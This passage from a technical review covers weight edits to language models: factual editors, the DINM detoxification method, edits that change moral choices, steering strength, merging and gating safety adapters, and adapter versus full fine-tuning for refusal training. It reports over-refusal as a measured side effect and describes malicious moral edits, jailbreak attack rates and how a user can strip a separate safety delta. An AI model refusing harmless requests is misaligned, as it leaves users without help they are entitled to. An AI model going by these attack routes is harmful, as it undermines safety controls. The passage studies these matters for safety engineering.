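| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

Each test compares the probabilities of two answers, so a model that had lost all its stored facts would score about 50% in every column. ROME and MEMIT scored close to that. AlphaEdit did far better, but it still lost over 20 points on similar subjects, presumably because the projection protects only keys like those in the Wikipedia sample. On six tests of general ability, AlphaEdit kept the model near its original level through 3,000 edits.

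### From facts to refusals

ROME and MEMIT get the key from the last token of a fact's subject. A behaviour such as refusing harmful requests has no single subject, and a harmful request may run over several sentences. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* that the two methods can't be used directly to change this kind of behaviour.

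Their alternative, DINM, also locates a layer, but edits it with a few steps of gradient descent instead of the closed formula. It needs one harmful request, with a safe and an unsafe answer. DINM picks the layer where the activations for the two answers differ most, then trains only the second MLP matrix in that layer to make the safe answer more likely. A penalty discourages changes to the model's reply to an ordinary question. DINM also appends a sentence to every user's message, asking the model to give the correct answer if the request is reasonable.

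To test it, Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called SafeEdit, which combines 540 harmful questions in nine categories with 48 jailbreak prompts. A classifier with about 97% accuracy labels each answer safe or unsafe. The next table shows the share of safe answers, averaged over five tests: the request used for the edit, its question without the jailbreak, and that request with a new jailbreak, a new question, or both.

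| Version | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.7% | 46.1% |
| Appended sentence only | 64.8% | 71.6% |
| Weight change only | 81.7% | 80.3% |
| Both (DINM) | 88.6% | 96.6% |
| Both, in a random layer | 80.3% | 67.9% |

The weight change worked without the sentence, although the sentence accounts for part of the main scores. One example was enough to protect against quite different requests. The choice of layer also mattered. On Mistral, editing a random layer gave worse results than using the sentence with no edit.

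DINM made the models too cautious and less fluent. When asked which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, edited models usually apologised and said they had no opinions. They also tended to repeat themselves. Mistral's score on general-knowledge questions fell from 51.2 to 47.5, and its summarisation score from 16.4 to 13.0.

Wang and colleagues suggest that DINM partly erases the weights responsible for toxicity, whereas conventional safety training only steers activations around them. The evidence for erasure is weak, since the toxicity of the edited weights fell by only 2.7% on their probe, and they describe the mechanism as hypothetical.

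### Editing moral choices

Another approach is to write a moral choice as a fact. In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) use a scenario as the subject and an action as the answer, then edit the model to choose a different action. They also edit judgements, with an action as the subject and "right" or "wrong" as the answer. *CounterMoral* (2026) edits moral judgements with ROME, mainly in GPT-2 XL, and takes the key from the last token of the phrase describing the action.

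Huang and colleagues assembled 1,001 scenarios from ten datasets, ranging from everyday manners to dilemmas with no clear answer. They edited nine open models towards good or harmful choices. ROME and a restricted form of fine-tuning worked in both directions and changed the chosen response more reliably than putting the desired behaviour in the prompt.

A single edit also shifted the model's accuracy on other moral scenarios. Huang and colleagues present this as a way to adjust a model's overall morality, and warn that attackers could use it too. But part of the stated goal was to leave behaviour on all other inputs unchanged, and the edits did not do that. The shift may occur because the scenarios share a question format. ROME's update acts on any input whose key overlaps with C⁻¹k\*, and prompts that end in the same way probably have similar keys.

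The paper calls the models agents, but they answered written questions and did not carry out tasks with tools. The experiments show that a factual editor can change a model's answer to a moral question, but they give little reason to think that the editor can confine the change to one situation or that the model would act on its new answer.

### Longer runs and generated text

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the AlphaEdit experiments and confirmed the main scores at 2,000 edits. They then continued to 10,000 edits. The table gives the share of edits for which the model favoured the new answer.

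| Model | Original | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 15.7% | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.8% | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1% | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.2% | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |

All four models were at chance level after 5,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the edits had used up the free directions. GPT-J's recovery after another 5,000 edits is hard to reconcile with that explanation, because more edits should have made its performance worse. Suresh and Hariharan don't settle whether the recovery is a measurement error. If it is, the scores at 5,000 edits are doubtful too.

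The damage to Llama-3-8B is better supported because it appears on other tests. Its score on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, had fallen from above 0.8 to below 0.1 after 10,000 edits. Its score on XSTest, which checks that a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that sound unsafe, dropped sharply after about 5,000. None of the edits was about safety, so a long series of factual corrections can apparently damage a model's refusal behaviour.

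How well AlphaEdit works also depends on the model's architecture. On Qwen2.5-3B, 99.8% of edits succeeded, but on Gemma-2-2B only 45.3% did. Gemma-2 rescales each MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, which may break the method's assumption that the weight change reaches the stream unaltered. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3, which scored 48.9% after editing, but that model had scored 46.4% before any edits, so the test may not suit it.

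Most of these scores compare the probabilities of two short answers, and a model can pass such a test while writing nonsense. Fang and colleagues had reported fluent text after editing, but the text Suresh and Hariharan generated with the released code was incoherent, partly because the code mishandled prompts of different lengths. Replacing that code brought the unedited models' scores closer to the published ones, but the edited models still wrote incoherently. Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether the editing itself or another fault in the code was responsible.

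### Edits in other languages

An edit made in English can fail to change a model's answers in other languages. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, used AlphaEdit to make edits in English to Llama-3.1-8B. The edited model favoured the new answer 97% of the time in English and 90% in German, but only 59% in Hindi, 58% in Chinese and 54% in Urdu. This suggests that the model doesn't store each fact once for all languages.

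ROME's formula shows how this can happen. Let k₁ be the subject's key in English, k₂ its key in another language, and r₁ the English residual. For k₂, the edit adds αr₁, where

α = (C⁻¹k₁)ᵀk₂ / ((C⁻¹k₁)ᵀk₁)

At layer 20, α averaged 0.21 for German, 0.09 for Chinese, 0.03 for Hindi and 0.02 for Urdu, so a Hindi prompt received about a fortieth of the English change. The change was also in the wrong direction. Verma and colleagues calculated the residual that an edit made directly in each language would need, and most of it was at right angles to r₁, so strengthening the English edit would not supply that part.

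They then trained the model to give the same subject similar keys in different languages. This raised α to between 0.52 and 0.86, but the effect on ROME edits varied by language. Their success rate rose from 47% to 59% in Urdu and from 34% to 40% in Chinese, barely changed in Hindi, and fell from 73% to 61% in German. The extra training also lowered scores on a multilingual reasoning test by 4 to 8 points.

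Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026), in *CLM-Bench*, found a similar separation using 1,010 facts written first in Chinese, many of them about Chinese history and literature. They applied 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B with MEMIT:

| Language of the edits | Accuracy in Chinese | Accuracy in English |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 63.2% | 19.6% |
| English | 44.4% | 75.5% |
| Both | 63.2% | 72.7% |

The 19.6% and 44.4% probably reflect no transfer. After edits with PMET, a weaker editor, the model scored about 20% in English and 42 to 43% in Chinese, whichever language the edit was made in. This suggests that the unedited model scores about the same.

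In these tests, after AlphaEdit made edits in Chinese, Llama-3-8B scored only 1.9% on the edited facts in Chinese and gave its original answers to only 2.2% of unrelated Chinese questions. These scores are far below those that Fang and colleagues reported for a larger number of English edits, so the method seems sensitive to the data, the batch size or the implementation.

Verma and colleagues warn that a safety correction made in one language may also fail in another, though they did not test any safety corrections. For facts, the simplest remedy is to make each edit in every language that matters, since combining edits in different languages with MEMIT worked almost as well in each language as making them separately.

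## Choosing the strength, combining deltas and storing them

After making a delta, a developer has to choose its strength λ, decide whether to combine it with other deltas, and either merge it into the weights or keep it in a separate file. Strength usually matters most, because a weak delta changes the model's behaviour little and a very strong one makes the model write nonsense.

### Measuring behaviour and competence separately

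Counting how many answers show a behaviour can be misleading at high strengths, because a model may lean strongly towards the behaviour but write so incoherently that few answers show it. Xu and colleagues therefore measured the leaning ("preference") and the competence ("utility") separately when they compared changed weight blocks, adapters and steering vectors. They changed layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT and layer 14 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They used the psychopathy and power-seeking tests and ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering models towards given concepts.

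Each question comes with two prepared answers, one that shows the concept and one that shows its opposite. If the model gives them probabilities P₊ and P₋, then

preference = ln(P₊ / P₋)

utility = ln((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

Both are log-odds, so zero means even odds. The formulas assume that the chance of writing a competent answer does not depend on which side the answer takes. Some made-up probabilities show how the two measures come apart:

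| Strength | P₊ | P₋ | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.060 | 0.020 | 1.10 | −2.44 |
| Moderate | 0.072 | 0.008 | 2.20 | −2.44 |
| Too high | 0.009 | 0.001 | 2.20 | −4.60 |

The moderate delta moves probability from one answer to the other. The excessive delta produces the same preference but moves most of the probability to other text. That text may still be good, since a model can answer well without matching either prepared answer, so utility in this sense is only a rough measure of competence.

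### How the two measures change with strength

For all three forms of update, preference rose almost linearly at low strengths, then levelled off. Utility peaked at or near λ = 0 and fell in both directions before settling at a low level.

Xu and colleagues suggest that training teaches the later layers to handle activations from a limited region, and that a strong push moves the activations out of it. They describe the loss with a factor

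D(λ) = (1 + (λ − m)²/L)^(−p)

where m is the strength at which the activations lie closest to the usual region, and L and p control how quickly D falls. Each direction of steering has its own m, L and p. Preference is then (aλ + c)·D(λ) plus a constant, and utility is a multiple of D(λ) plus a constant. For example, let m = 0, L = 9 and p = 0.5, with preference equal to 2λ·D(λ) and utility to 4·D(λ):

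| λ | D(λ) | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.90 | 3.79 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 4.24 | 2.83 |
| 9 | 0.32 | 5.69 | 1.26 |
| 27 | 0.11 | 5.96 | 0.44 |

Going from 9 to 27 adds almost nothing to preference but removes two-thirds of the remaining utility.

These formulas fit the measured curves closely, with R², the share of the variation that a formula accounts for, above 0.95 in most settings. But the preference formula has nine adjustable numbers, which is enough to fit most smooth curves. Xu and colleagues also use the curves to infer the distance from the usual region instead of measuring it, so a good fit is weak evidence for their explanation.

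The fitted curves were less reliable at predicting new data. When curves fitted on training questions were applied to test questions, the utility predictions for steering vectors mostly remained accurate. But the preference predictions for changed weight blocks on AxBench had R² values from −1.2 to −12, and three of the four for adapters were also negative. A negative value means that the prediction was worse than guessing the average. AxBench had only eight test questions per concept, which may explain some of the failures. Even so, developers should measure the effect of a weight delta at each strength rather than calculate it from a fitted curve.

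Xu and colleagues also used the two measures to design a training objective called SPLIT. With L₊ = −ln P₊ and L₋ = −ln P₋, it minimises

c₁L₊ + c₂L₋ + γ·max(0, θ − (L₋ − L₊))

The first two terms keep both answers likely, which protects utility. The difference L₋ − L₊ is the preference log-odds, so the last term pushes preference up until it reaches the target θ. The constants c₁, c₂ and γ set the balance between the terms.

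SPLIT gave the highest AxBench concept score for both models and all three forms of update. It also led in four of the six cases on a combined score for concept, instruction following and fluency, and an earlier objective called RePS led in the other two. The largest gain was for adapters on Qwen, from 1.40 to 1.64 out of 2. The other leads were below 0.1 on 80 test questions, so they could easily be due to chance.

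### A procedure for choosing λ

Theory gives a reason to start with small values. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) studied a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. They proved that when the strength λ is near zero, steering raises the model's prediction error in proportion to λ squared. Since preference rises roughly in proportion to λ, doubling a small λ roughly doubles the gain in preference but quadruples the increase in error. They found the same U-shaped error curve in real language models.

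At very high strengths, the steering vector is much larger than everything else in the residual stream. Normalisation then leaves only its direction, so the model predicts the same tokens whatever the prompt. A rank-one weight delta should fail in much the same way, because its output always lies along one line.

A strength of 1 is not necessarily the best choice, even for a delta from ordinary fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues scaled the delta of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. On most of their eight tests, strengths below 1 did better than strengths above 1. The exception was instruction following, which improved considerably above 1. Other models showed different patterns on the same tests.

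Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend finding the strength at which the model breaks down, then looking below it for the strongest effect that stays within a limit on lost quality. With held-out data, a developer can do this as follows:

1. Divide the held-out prompts into a selection set and a final test set. Include prompts that should trigger the behaviour, ordinary tasks, and borderline cases such as harmless questions that sound dangerous.
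2. Decide in advance how much utility the edit may cost, for example one point of accuracy on mathematics.
3. Try widely spaced strengths, such as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the delta's natural size, until the model repeats itself or ignores the prompt.
4. Try closer values below that point. Score complete answers as well as probabilities.
5. Keep the smallest λ that reaches the target behaviour within the utility limit. If none does, the delta needs improving.
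6. Run the final test set once, at the chosen λ.

The last step matters because the best of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. Side effects can also rule out the strength with the best score. For example, *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) found that the benefit rose to a single peak as strength increased, but in some settings its final tests used a different strength because the peak strength did worse on side-effect checks.

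### When deltas add cleanly

Adding two deltas to a model gives

W' = W + λ₁ΔW₁ + λ₂ΔW₂

On an input h meant for the first delta, the second delta also adds λ₂ΔW₂·h. *SeqLoRA* (2026), which combines adapters for image generation, calls this unwanted term crosstalk. It is zero only if the second delta maps h to zero.

Suppose that the input is h = (2, 0) and the first delta adds (2, 0) to the output, as intended. Let the second delta be uvᵀ, and set both strengths to 1:

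| Row v | Column u | Second delta adds | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (0.5, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| (0.5, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |

In the top row of the table, the second delta does not respond to the input. In the middle row it adds an unwanted change, and in the bottom row it cancels half of the intended change.

*A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) gives a more general condition. If the inputs for different tasks are nearly at right angles to one another and to the pre-training inputs, each adapter's task stays almost as secure after merging as it would if the inputs were exactly at right angles. Real prompts share vocabulary, grammar and formatting, so this condition rarely holds exactly.

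Comparing the deltas themselves is not enough to tell whether they will interfere. In the middle row, the second delta is [[0, 0], [0.5, 1]]. If the first is [[1, 0], [0, 0]], the two have no nonzero entries in the same position, so their cosine is zero, but they still interfere on this input. This may partly explain why *PermDoRA* (2026) found that merging methods based on the adapters' geometry did not substantially reduce interference.

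Deltas in several layers can also interact through the non-linear parts of the model. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measured this by applying pairs of deltas over a grid of strengths. If the effects simply add, the merged model's score for each possible next token should be

score with delta 1 + score with delta 2 − score of the base model

They measured how far the merged model's predictions were from this sum, and divided that by how far the merged model's predictions were from the base model's. A ratio of 0% means that the effects add exactly, but it does not rule out crosstalk, because two deltas whose effects add exactly can still cancel each other.

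For Qwen2.5-1.5B, after rescaling the deltas to the same size, the ratios on code prompts were:

| Deltas combined | Interaction ratio |
|---|---|
| Code and a random direction | about 0.4% |
| Code and mathematics | 2.5% |
| Code and safety | 8.5% |
| Two training runs on code | 9.3% |

The choice of prompts mattered as much as the choice of deltas. The safety pair exceeded the mathematics pair by 6.0 points on code prompts and 7.6 on general instructions, but by only 0.1 on mathematics prompts. The gap on code and general instructions also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B and in a small model with full fine-tuning.

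A developer who tests a merge only in the adapters' training format could miss the interaction. On another set of code prompts, Zhu and colleagues measured a gap of 6.9 points with plain text, 0.3 with the template from the adapters' training, and 12.5 with Qwen's own chat template, which the adapters had not seen. It is less clear how much the interaction affects complete answers, because the ratio covers only the first token, and tests that ran the generated code were inconclusive.

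Some combinations do work. Perin and colleagues suppressed three traits in Llama at once, though even then the model's output became less coherent. After combining deltas, a developer should retune their strengths together and test each behaviour with the other deltas switched on and off.

As with subtraction, the developer should multiply each adapter's B and A together before adding the results. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) shows that averaging two adapters' A matrices and B matrices before multiplying them gives each adapter a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.5, and creates cross terms such as B₁A₂ that belong to neither task.

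### Applying a delta only when needed

A fixed λ applies the same weight change to every prompt. For a safety delta, this can mean needless refusals and worse answers to ordinary questions. *CLEAR* (2026) replaces the fixed strength with a number g between 0 and 1 that depends on the prompt:

output = (W + g·ΔW)·h

A small network called a gate calculates g from the model's activations in three layers. The model first processes the prompt with the adapter off, and g then sets the adapter's strength for the whole reply. The gate has about 664,000 weights for Gemma-2-2B and about 2.1 million for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

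The gate and the adapter train together on about 262,000 labelled prompts, including jailbreaks and harmless prompts written to resemble them. The adapter learns only from harmful requests paired with safe replies. The gate learns to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, with an extra penalty when a harmful prompt's g does not exceed a harmless one's by a set margin. In a test on Gemma-2-2B, removing both this penalty and the extra weight on deceptive prompts raised attack success from 0% to 3.25% and refusals of harmless prompts from 9.6% to 14.4%.

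The next table gives the main results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, measures attack success, and XSTest measures needless refusals.

| Version | Attack success | Needless refusals | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.3% | 2.8% | 75.1% | 66.8% |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.0% | 10.8% | 66.3% | 63.9% |
| Adapter always on | 0.0% | 6.4% | 66.7% | 64.2% |
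| Gated adapter (CLEAR) | 0.5% | 4.8% | 73.5% | 63.6% |

The gated adapter stopped nearly all the attacks and kept 7.1 points more GSM8K accuracy than full fine-tuning. It also kept 6.7 points more than the same kind of adapter when always on, though the always-on adapter was slightly better at stopping attacks.

The MMLU score fell slightly further with the gated method than with the other two, perhaps because the gate partly opens on questions about subjects such as medicine or security. On Gemma-2-2B, the gated model refused 9.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.4% for the always-on adapter. The gate separated harmful from harmless prompts better in larger models. On Qwen2.5-7B, the method cut the attack success rate from 29% to 2% without changing the GSM8K score.

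The gate is also a single point of failure, because a harmful prompt with a low g gets little or no protection. In a test where attackers altered the model's activations directly, the gated version resisted better than the alternatives. But it also used a separate defence that moves activations back towards those of harmless prompts, so the test doesn't show how well the gate would resist on its own. The experiments covered only single-turn conversations, in which the harmful intent has to appear in the first prompt.

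A related method, *LoRA on the Go* (2025), selects a few of many adapters for each input and weights their outputs by changing only their scaling factors. Both methods require the deltas to stay separate from the base weights.

### Merging the delta or keeping it separate

A merged delta doesn't slow the model down, but each merged copy can serve only one version of the model, as *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (2026) points out. A server that keeps the adapters separate can process requests for different versions together.

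Keeping an adapter separate adds little arithmetic but can add considerable time. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter adds about 0.4% to the multiplications. *EpiLoRA* (2026) measured a 42 to 55% increase in the time per layer when a server handled one request at a time on recent Nvidia GPUs, probably because small multiplications use such hardware inefficiently. A server also can't reuse the calculations it stored for a prompt under one adapter to answer the same prompt under another.

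Storage is rarely an obstacle for small deltas. *Scute* (2026) reports that a rank-64 adapter takes 0.34 gigabytes, that more compact formats take a few megabytes, and that 1,024 of the compact deltas fit on a single GPU.

A separate delta is also easier to undo. In theory, subtracting a merged delta restores the original weights, but rounding can prevent this. In the common bfloat16 format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.003 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1. Subtracting 0.003 later gives about 0.996. After merging a delta, it is therefore safer to keep the original checkpoint and restore from that.

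Storing the delta in a separate file makes auditing easier, because a reviewer can see exactly which weights changed and run the same prompts with and without the delta. A merged model looks like any other checkpoint, and the reviewer needs the exact base model to recover the change. But a user with access to the files can easily remove a separate safety delta. Merging offers little protection against this if the base model is public, because the user can go back to it.

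### Pruning and compressing deltas

A delta from full fine-tuning has as many numbers as the model itself, so storing many of them takes a lot of space. Lossless compression saves relatively little, so making the files much smaller requires approximating the delta. For example, *ULPack* (2026) only reduced the delta of a fine-tuned GPT-2 to 66% of its original size.

DARE, a method from 2024, drops each entry of the delta at random with probability p and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). At p = 0.9, about one entry in ten remains and becomes ten times larger, so the average change stays the same. Models often perform almost as well with 90% of the entries removed, and sometimes with 99% removed.

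Tang and colleagues tried to explain this and other forms of compression with one formula. If compression changes the weights by E, the model's loss changes by approximately

E·∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss, averaged along the path between the two sets of weights. Random deletion makes some terms of this sum positive and others negative. Across billions of weights, they roughly cancel.

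To test the explanation, Tang and colleagues rescaled selected entries of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's delta. GSM8K accuracy was 75 to 76% when they chose the entries at random and 74 to 76% when they chose them by sign. Accuracy fell to between 0 and 27% when they chose them by the sign of the product of each entry and its gradient, which prevents the terms from cancelling.

The random errors cancel best when the delta spreads over very many weights. The error in each entry has a variance of p/(1 − p) times the entry squared, which rises from 9 times at p = 0.9 to 99 times at p = 0.99. Random deletion is therefore probably a poor choice for a small targeted edit such as Astra's, which is already compact.

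Other methods simplify the delta systematically, by keeping only its largest entries or reducing its rank. In Tang and colleagues' analysis, these methods usually reduced performance somewhat, because their errors don't necessarily cancel out. BitDelta, which stores only the sign of each entry and one average size for the whole matrix, had the same problem.

Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov (2025), in *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates*, keep the signs but use a separate size for each row or each column. For example, take

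ΔW = [[0.4, −0.4], [0.1, 0.1]]

The average size is 0.25, so BitDelta's starting approximation is [[0.25, −0.25], [0.25, 0.25]]. With sizes of 0.4 and 0.1 for the two rows, the new method recovers the delta exactly. For real matrices, it adjusts the sizes so that each layer's output matches that of the fine-tuned model on a small sample of web text, then keeps the row or column version, whichever matches better.

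The compressed files were 5.2 to 7.8 times smaller than the full models. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, applying the delta to a loaded base model took 0.80 seconds, compared with 2.08 seconds to load the full fine-tuned model. Average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests hardly changed:

| Model | Uncompressed | One size per matrix | Row or column sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 69.3% | 70.0% | 70.2% |
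| Qwen3-14B | 71.3% | 71.1% | 71.7% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 70.7% | 71.1% | 71.0% |

These tests reveal little about whether compression preserves a change in behaviour, because they cover common sense and elementary science, on which the base models probably do nearly as well without any delta. Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov did not test refusals, honesty or tone. Compression could weaken a safety delta without changing any score in the table. A developer should therefore compress the delta before choosing λ, or repeat the behaviour tests after compressing it.

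## How small trained deltas compare with full fine-tuning

A developer can train a delta by updating every weight or by training only a low-rank adapter. The adapter needs less memory, but that saving is of little use if the adapter changes the behaviour less reliably or damages the model more. Published comparisons disagree on both points, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers ran the training.

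### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison trains both methods on the same examples and separately tunes each one's learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. When Thinking Machines Lab tuned the rate for 14 Llama and Qwen models, adapters worked best at about 10 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, or roughly 15 times in runs of under about 100 steps. Using one rate for both therefore puts at least one method at a disadvantage.

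*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares adapters with full fine-tuning on a simpler problem, classifying prompts as safe or unsafe. In the first test, with 15 runs per method, full fine-tuning scored about two points higher, but the result was inconclusive. With a tuned learning rate for each method, adapters scored 84.5% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, close enough to count as equivalent. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) reports that variants of LoRA also reached much the same accuracy, although their best learning rates differed by more than a factor of ten.

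The comparison should also cover several checkpoints from each run. For example, full fine-tuning might refuse 92% of harmful requests after one pass through the data, with a utility score of 70, and 99% after three passes, with a score of 55. An adapter might finish at 92% with a score of 68. Comparing only the final checkpoints would make the adapter look 13 points better on utility, but at the same refusal rate full fine-tuning is 2 points ahead. Researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing Pareto frontiers. A method's frontier consists of the checkpoints that none of its other checkpoints beats on both measures.

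In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) propose two rules for choosing among runs. One adds the gain on the new task to the change in the average score for other abilities, and picks the run with the largest sum. The other picks the run with the largest gain among those that lose no more than a set amount elsewhere, much like the rule for choosing λ. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions, choosing a run by its chemistry score alone gained 2.2 more points on chemistry but lost 7.1 more points elsewhere.

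Tests of a safety delta need to measure safety, needless refusals and utility together. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect safety score and fails every utility test, even if it has forgotten nothing. Unless the tests count needless refusals, its utility failures look the same as lost knowledge.

### Refusal training on instruction-tuned models

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared small trained deltas with full fine-tuning on four instruction-tuned models. They trained the models on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts from SafeEdit, the benchmark Wang and colleagues built to test DINM. They tried both refusal training, which shows the model a safe answer to each prompt, and preference training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which pairs each safe answer with an unsafe one. For full fine-tuning, they also tried mixing in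 12,000 ordinary examples to protect other abilities.

In the table, "attacks" is the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreaks from outside the training data. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: attacks | MMLU | MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B: attacks | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3 | 54.5 | 45.8 | 40.1 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| Refusals, full, safety data only | 0.05 | 9.3 | 32.6 | 0.05 | 67.2 | 60.4 |
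| Refusals, full, mixed data | 15.3 | 63.4 | 42.0 | 16.3 | 68.8 | 61.4 |
| Refusals, adapter, safety data only | 0.45 | 53.5 | 45.6 | 7.8 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Preferences, full, safety data only | 6.5 | 11.8 | 45.8 | 16.0 | 70.0 | 66.4 |
| Preferences, full, mixed data | 21.2 | 55.0 | 47.4 | 30.0 | 70.5 | 69.2 |
| Preferences, adapter, safety data only | 11.2 | 54.4 | 46.2 | 29.4 | 70.2 | 71.6 |

On Llama, refusal training nearly eliminated successful attacks with both full fine-tuning and the adapter. Full fine-tuning cut the MMLU score from 54.5 to 9.3, whereas the adapter cut it only to 53.5. On Qwen, the adapter scored almost 10 points higher than full fine-tuning on MATH-500, but 7.8% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 0.05% for full fine-tuning. On two other jailbreak tests, SG-Bench and SaladBench, the adapter reduced Qwen's attack success rate to about 1%.

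Mixing in ordinary examples protected most utility scores but lost much of the safety gain. Llama ended up barely safer than before on WildJailbreak, though its attack success rate fell to about 3% on the other two tests. LIMA, a small hand-written set of examples, led to the largest safety gains and the most damage, while the much larger OpenOrca set led to the smallest gains and the least damage. Mou and colleagues did not train adapters on mixed data, so we can't tell how the two methods compare there.

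With preference training, adapters improved safety less than full fine-tuning did and had little effect on utility. They may not have trained for long enough. An adapter's matrix B starts at zero, so its early steps barely change the model. Mou and colleagues gave full fine-tuning only one pass through the preference data, compared with three for refusal training. If the adapters also had one pass, the slow start would have taken up a larger share of their training.

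The other two models showed a similar pattern. On Mistral-7B, full fine-tuning on refusals alone cut a score for open-ended conversation from 6.6 to 3.1 out of 10, while the adapter cut it to 6.2. On Qwen2.5-14B, the adapter reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 29.6% to 6.1%. It also lowered MMLU from 75.5 to 73.3, while full fine-tuning lowered it to 45.2. The larger model needed a rank-16 adapter for its best result.

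### What an MMLU score of 9.3 means

Guessing scores about 25 on MMLU, so a score of 9.3 means the model usually didn't choose an option at all. Mou and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it began with the right option, and on reading the outputs they found that the fully fine-tuned models often refused harmless requests. Needless refusals and ignored formatting instructions therefore explain the fall better than lost knowledge does.

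The other Llama scores also seem to depend on format. Adding ordinary examples raised MMLU to 63.4, well above the original model's 54.5, but the original model scored 68 in Perin and colleagues' tests. Format also mattered when Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on new tasks. At their highest learning rate, scores on tests that require written answers fell by 20 to 49 points, while scores on fixed-option tests fell by only 3 to 8.

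A model that refuses multiple-choice questions is still badly damaged, but this kind of damage may be easier to repair. For example, a developer could apply the full delta at λ = 0.5 and check whether the needless refusals disappear before the jailbreak protection does. Mou and colleagues did not try other strengths.

Their study does well on learning rates by the standards above. They used 0.000001 for full fine-tuning and 0.00001 for adapters, the tenfold ratio that Thinking Machines Lab recommends. But they report only final checkpoints, and full fine-tuning may have continued far past the point where the model was safe enough. They also had no benchmark for needless refusals.

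Another experiment suggests that the training schedule matters a great deal. The researchers divided the 15 types of jailbreak in the training data into three groups and introduced them in three rounds. After full preference training on this schedule, Llama had an attack success rate of 8.7% on WildJailbreak and an MMLU score of 44.7. Training on all 15 types at once had given 6.5% and 11.8. The rounds gave weaker protection on SaladBench (10.9% against 4.0%), but they avoided most of the drop in MMLU even though every weight was free to change.

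In the CLEAR experiments, which did count needless refusals, adapters had a smaller advantage over full fine-tuning. The always-on adapter caused fewer needless refusals than full fine-tuning but lost just as much accuracy on GSM8K.

### Does orthogonality explain the difference?

Mou and colleagues argue that adapters do less damage because they respond to different inputs from the original weights. If V₀ holds the leading input directions from the singular value decomposition of W as its columns, and V_Δ those of ΔW, the entries of

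V_Δᵀ V₀

are the cosines between them. Mou and colleagues took eight directions from each and used the largest cosine as a measure of overlap. In the matrices with the most overlap, it was typically below 0.1 for adapters and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

A delta with little overlap should have little effect on most ordinary prompts, and measurements of the activations are consistent with this. In most layers, the adapters changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did, but they generally changed the activations less on ordinary prompts and more on jailbreaks.

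The activations are better evidence than the cosines. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016, and the largest of 64 such cosines is usually around 0.04. A random delta would therefore also pass the test for orthogonality, and the high overlap for full fine-tuning is the unusual result. A large weight matrix also has thousands of input directions, so a delta can avoid the top eight while overlapping with many of the others.

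Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*. They compared singular vectors before and after training and found that adapters introduce strong new directions, which they call "intruder dimensions", that resemble none of the originals. Full fine-tuning almost never produced them. In Llama-2-7B, they appeared in adapters with ranks up to at least 256 but not in a rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics. When the researchers scaled the intruders down after training, the model predicted ordinary text much better and lost little of what it had learned, so the intruders were causing forgetting.

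So new directions seem to protect the model in one study and harm it in the other, possibly because the studies look at opposite sides of the matrix. Mou and colleagues compare input directions, which determine when the delta acts. The method that Shuttleworth and colleagues describe for finding intruders compares output directions, which determine what the layer writes. An adapter that responds only to jailbreaks can write in an unfamiliar direction without affecting how the model handles other text, but an adapter for programming has to respond to a much wider range of inputs.

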